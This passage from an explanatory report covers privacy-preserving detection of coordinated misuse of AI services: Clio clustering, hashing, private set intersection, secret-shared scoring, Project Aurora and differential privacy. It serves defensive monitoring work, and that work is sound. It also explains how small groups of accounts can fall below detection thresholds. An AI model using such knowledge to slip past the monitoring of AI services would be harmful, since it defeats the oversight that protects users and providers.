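Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were writing spam to raise websites' search rankings. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts used similarly structured prompts, and Anthropic removed the network. It also found people reselling access to Claude without permission. Both are examples of detection from grouped records, although Anthropic has not published a detection rate.

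To ban the accounts, someone had to identify the group's members. Clio reduces how many people's conversations investigators need to see, but it can't keep everyone anonymous if the purpose is to stop particular accounts. Its privacy protection also depends on language models identifying private information, so it offers no mathematical guarantee.

The minimum group size can also hide coordinated accounts. With a minimum of 50 accounts, the results would omit the 29 accounts of the propagandist in Bangladesh unless the system grouped them with other people's. Lowering the minimum to 20 would keep them in the results, but it would also keep descriptions of many small groups of honest users.

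Companies could exchange descriptions of suspicious groups of accounts without naming customers. If one company reported that 300 accounts were requesting login scripts in an unusual format, another could look for the same format in its own records. A match would not prove that the same operator ran both groups.

### Why coded lists are easy to read

Two companies might try to compare phone numbers or addresses by exchanging hashes, which are codes that a computer calculates from the data. The same phone number always produces the same code, and nobody can run the calculation backwards to get the number.

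But anyone can hash every possible number and look for matches. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers in ten seconds. The older and still common type of network address, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion possible values, which the same computer can try in just over four seconds.

Hashing works much better for data that nobody can guess. The same computer would need about 10²² years to try every possible access key made of 128 random bits. Companies can therefore safely compare hashes of stolen keys, but not hashes of customers' phone numbers. Mixing a shared secret into each hash would keep outsiders from guessing, but every member of the exchange would know the secret and could still work out the others' lists by guessing.

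### Finding the entries that two lists share

Private set intersection lets two companies find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. In one version, each company keeps a secret number. The companies turn each entry into a number by an agreed method. One company raises that number to the power of its secret, and the other raises the result to the power of its own. After each step, they keep only the remainder from dividing by a large prime.

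Suppose an address on both lists becomes the number 3, the prime is 23, and the companies' secrets are 5 and 7. The first company calculates 3⁵ = 243, divides by 23, and sends the remainder, 13, to the second company. The second calculates 13⁷, which leaves a remainder of 9. For its own copy of the address, the second company calculates 3⁷ and sends the remainder, 2, to the first. The first calculates 2⁵ = 32, which also leaves 9. The results match because the order in which the companies apply their secrets doesn't matter. An address that became 4 would end up as 16, so it would not match.

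When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, neither company can work out the other's secret, so neither can decode or guess the other's entries by itself. A company can still cheat by putting every possible address on its own list, because the intersection would then be the other company's whole list. To prevent this, the companies need to limit the length of the lists or have an auditor check them.

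The method can find a stolen key, payment card or network address that appears in two companies' records. It finds only exact matches, so it can't link different addresses used by the same attacker. The companies must also decide which customers to compare. Comparing all of them shows each company which of its honest customers also use the other, while comparing only strongly suspected accounts misses campaigns that look harmless to both.

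In the hospital example, the four organisations could each list the most suspicious 5.6 per cent of a million addresses and then compare lists. About ten harmless addresses would appear on all four lists by chance, the same number of false alarms as before. There is a 44 per cent chance that at least one of the attacker's 12 addresses appears on all four, compared with a 73 per cent chance of finding at least one when the exchange adds up the scores. Comparing lists is less effective because an address that narrowly misses one list is dropped, however suspicious it looks to the other three organisations.

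### Adding up scores that nobody sees

Secure computation can recover most of that loss. It lets several organisations calculate a result from their combined data while each keeps its own data secret. One way is to split every score into random pieces and send each piece to a computer run by a different organisation.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A's score of 2 | 7 | −9 | 4 | 2 |
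| Provider B's score of 1 | −3 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Total on each computer | 4 | −4 | 3 | 3 |

Each computer adds up the pieces it received, and the three totals together give the combined score of 3. No computer has enough pieces to work out either provider's score. (Real systems choose the pieces from a fixed range so that one piece reveals nothing about the score.) The computers can also check whether the total exceeds the alarm limit without revealing the total, so the exchange learns only which addresses raised an alarm.

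In principle, this gives the same 73 per cent chance of detection as the open exchange of scores, without giving anyone a list of all the addresses. The organisations still have to match their records for each address secretly, which takes more computation. The protection fails if the operators of all three computers combine their pieces.

More complicated analysis is possible but slower. Adding numbers under this kind of protection takes little computation, but having a language model read conversations would take a huge amount. Instead, each provider could run its own monitor as usual and contribute only the scores. The analysts must then decide in advance what to calculate, and can't do what the volunteers at DShield did and browse the data for patterns they hadn't thought of.

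Secure computation also doesn't verify that members submit honest scores. A member could submit high scores for a competitor's customers, and nobody would see where they had come from. After an alarm, investigators still have to ask the members for the underlying records, and an independent person could approve each request. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend public investment in privacy-preserving technology to support agent identifiers, which members could match more reliably than addresses.

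### A test with simulated banks

Banks have a similar problem with money laundering, since criminals move money through several banks so that each sees only a few ordinary payments. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, tested joint detection in *Project Aurora* (2023). Its researchers created artificial payment records, including laundering schemes, for many banks in several countries.

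They trained machine-learning models to find the schemes, including models that analyse the network of payments between accounts. They compared what the models could find using records from one bank, from all the banks in a country, and from banks in several countries. They also tried methods that protected the records, such as calculating with encrypted data and training a shared model without moving data out of each bank.

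The Bank for International Settlements reported that joint analysis detected up to three times as many money-laundering schemes as banks working separately, and reduced false alarms by up to 80 per cent. Both figures are best results rather than averages. They support the idea that pooling can help institutions find what they miss separately, even when they don't share their raw records.

Because the data is artificial, the results are weaker evidence about real banks. The researchers decided how the simulated launderers behaved, and real criminals may behave differently. Real customers may also form harmless groups that the simulation didn't include. Khilar had the same problem when a detector that had done well on standard datasets raised far more false alarms on real conversations.

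AI companies would also have less information for linking records than the banks do. The record of a payment between two banks includes an account at each, so it already contains the link that investigators need. When an attacker sends one request to Claude and another to GPT, neither record contains any reference to the other.

### Hiding individuals with noise

Differential privacy protects people by adding enough random noise to published figures to guarantee that any result is almost as likely whether or not a particular person is in the data. Including one person can multiply the probability of any result by at most *e*^*ε*, where *ε* is the privacy parameter. A smaller *ε* gives more protection but requires more noise. Chan and colleagues mention the method as a way to publish summaries of agents' activity.

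Suppose a provider counts how many accounts ask about each of 100,000 topics in a day. Each account is counted under only one topic, so adding or removing an account changes one count by 1. The provider adds random noise to each count, drawn from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero) with a scale of 10. This corresponds to *ε* = 1/10, so one account's presence changes the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 per cent.

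The chance that the noise adds at least 50 to a count is

½ × *e*^(−50/10) ≈ 0.0034.

Among 100,000 topics, about 340 would therefore show a rise of 50 accounts or more even if nothing had changed. To reduce this to about one false rise a day, the provider would have to ignore any rise below 108 accounts.

| Accounts in a campaign on one topic | Chance of showing a rise of at least 50 | Chance of showing a rise of at least 108 |
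|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 22% |
| 150 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| False rises among 100,000 topics | about 340 | about 1 |

The table assumes that the usual number of accounts on each topic is known and steady. Real counts fluctuate, which makes small campaigns even harder to notice. Publishing new counts every day gradually weakens the protection, because someone can average out the noise for a user who asks about the same topic each day. Keeping the original level of protection over a month would require about 30 times as much noise in each day's counts.

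Noisy counts can therefore reveal that thousands of accounts have started asking for the same thing, as in the largest copying campaigns, but they would hide the propagandist's 29 accounts and the hospital attacker's 12 addresses. They also can't identify the accounts responsible for a rise, since differential privacy is designed to prevent that. A provider could publish noisy counts for outsiders and let a small team search the exact records, but the privacy of the people in those records would then depend on the limits on that team's access.
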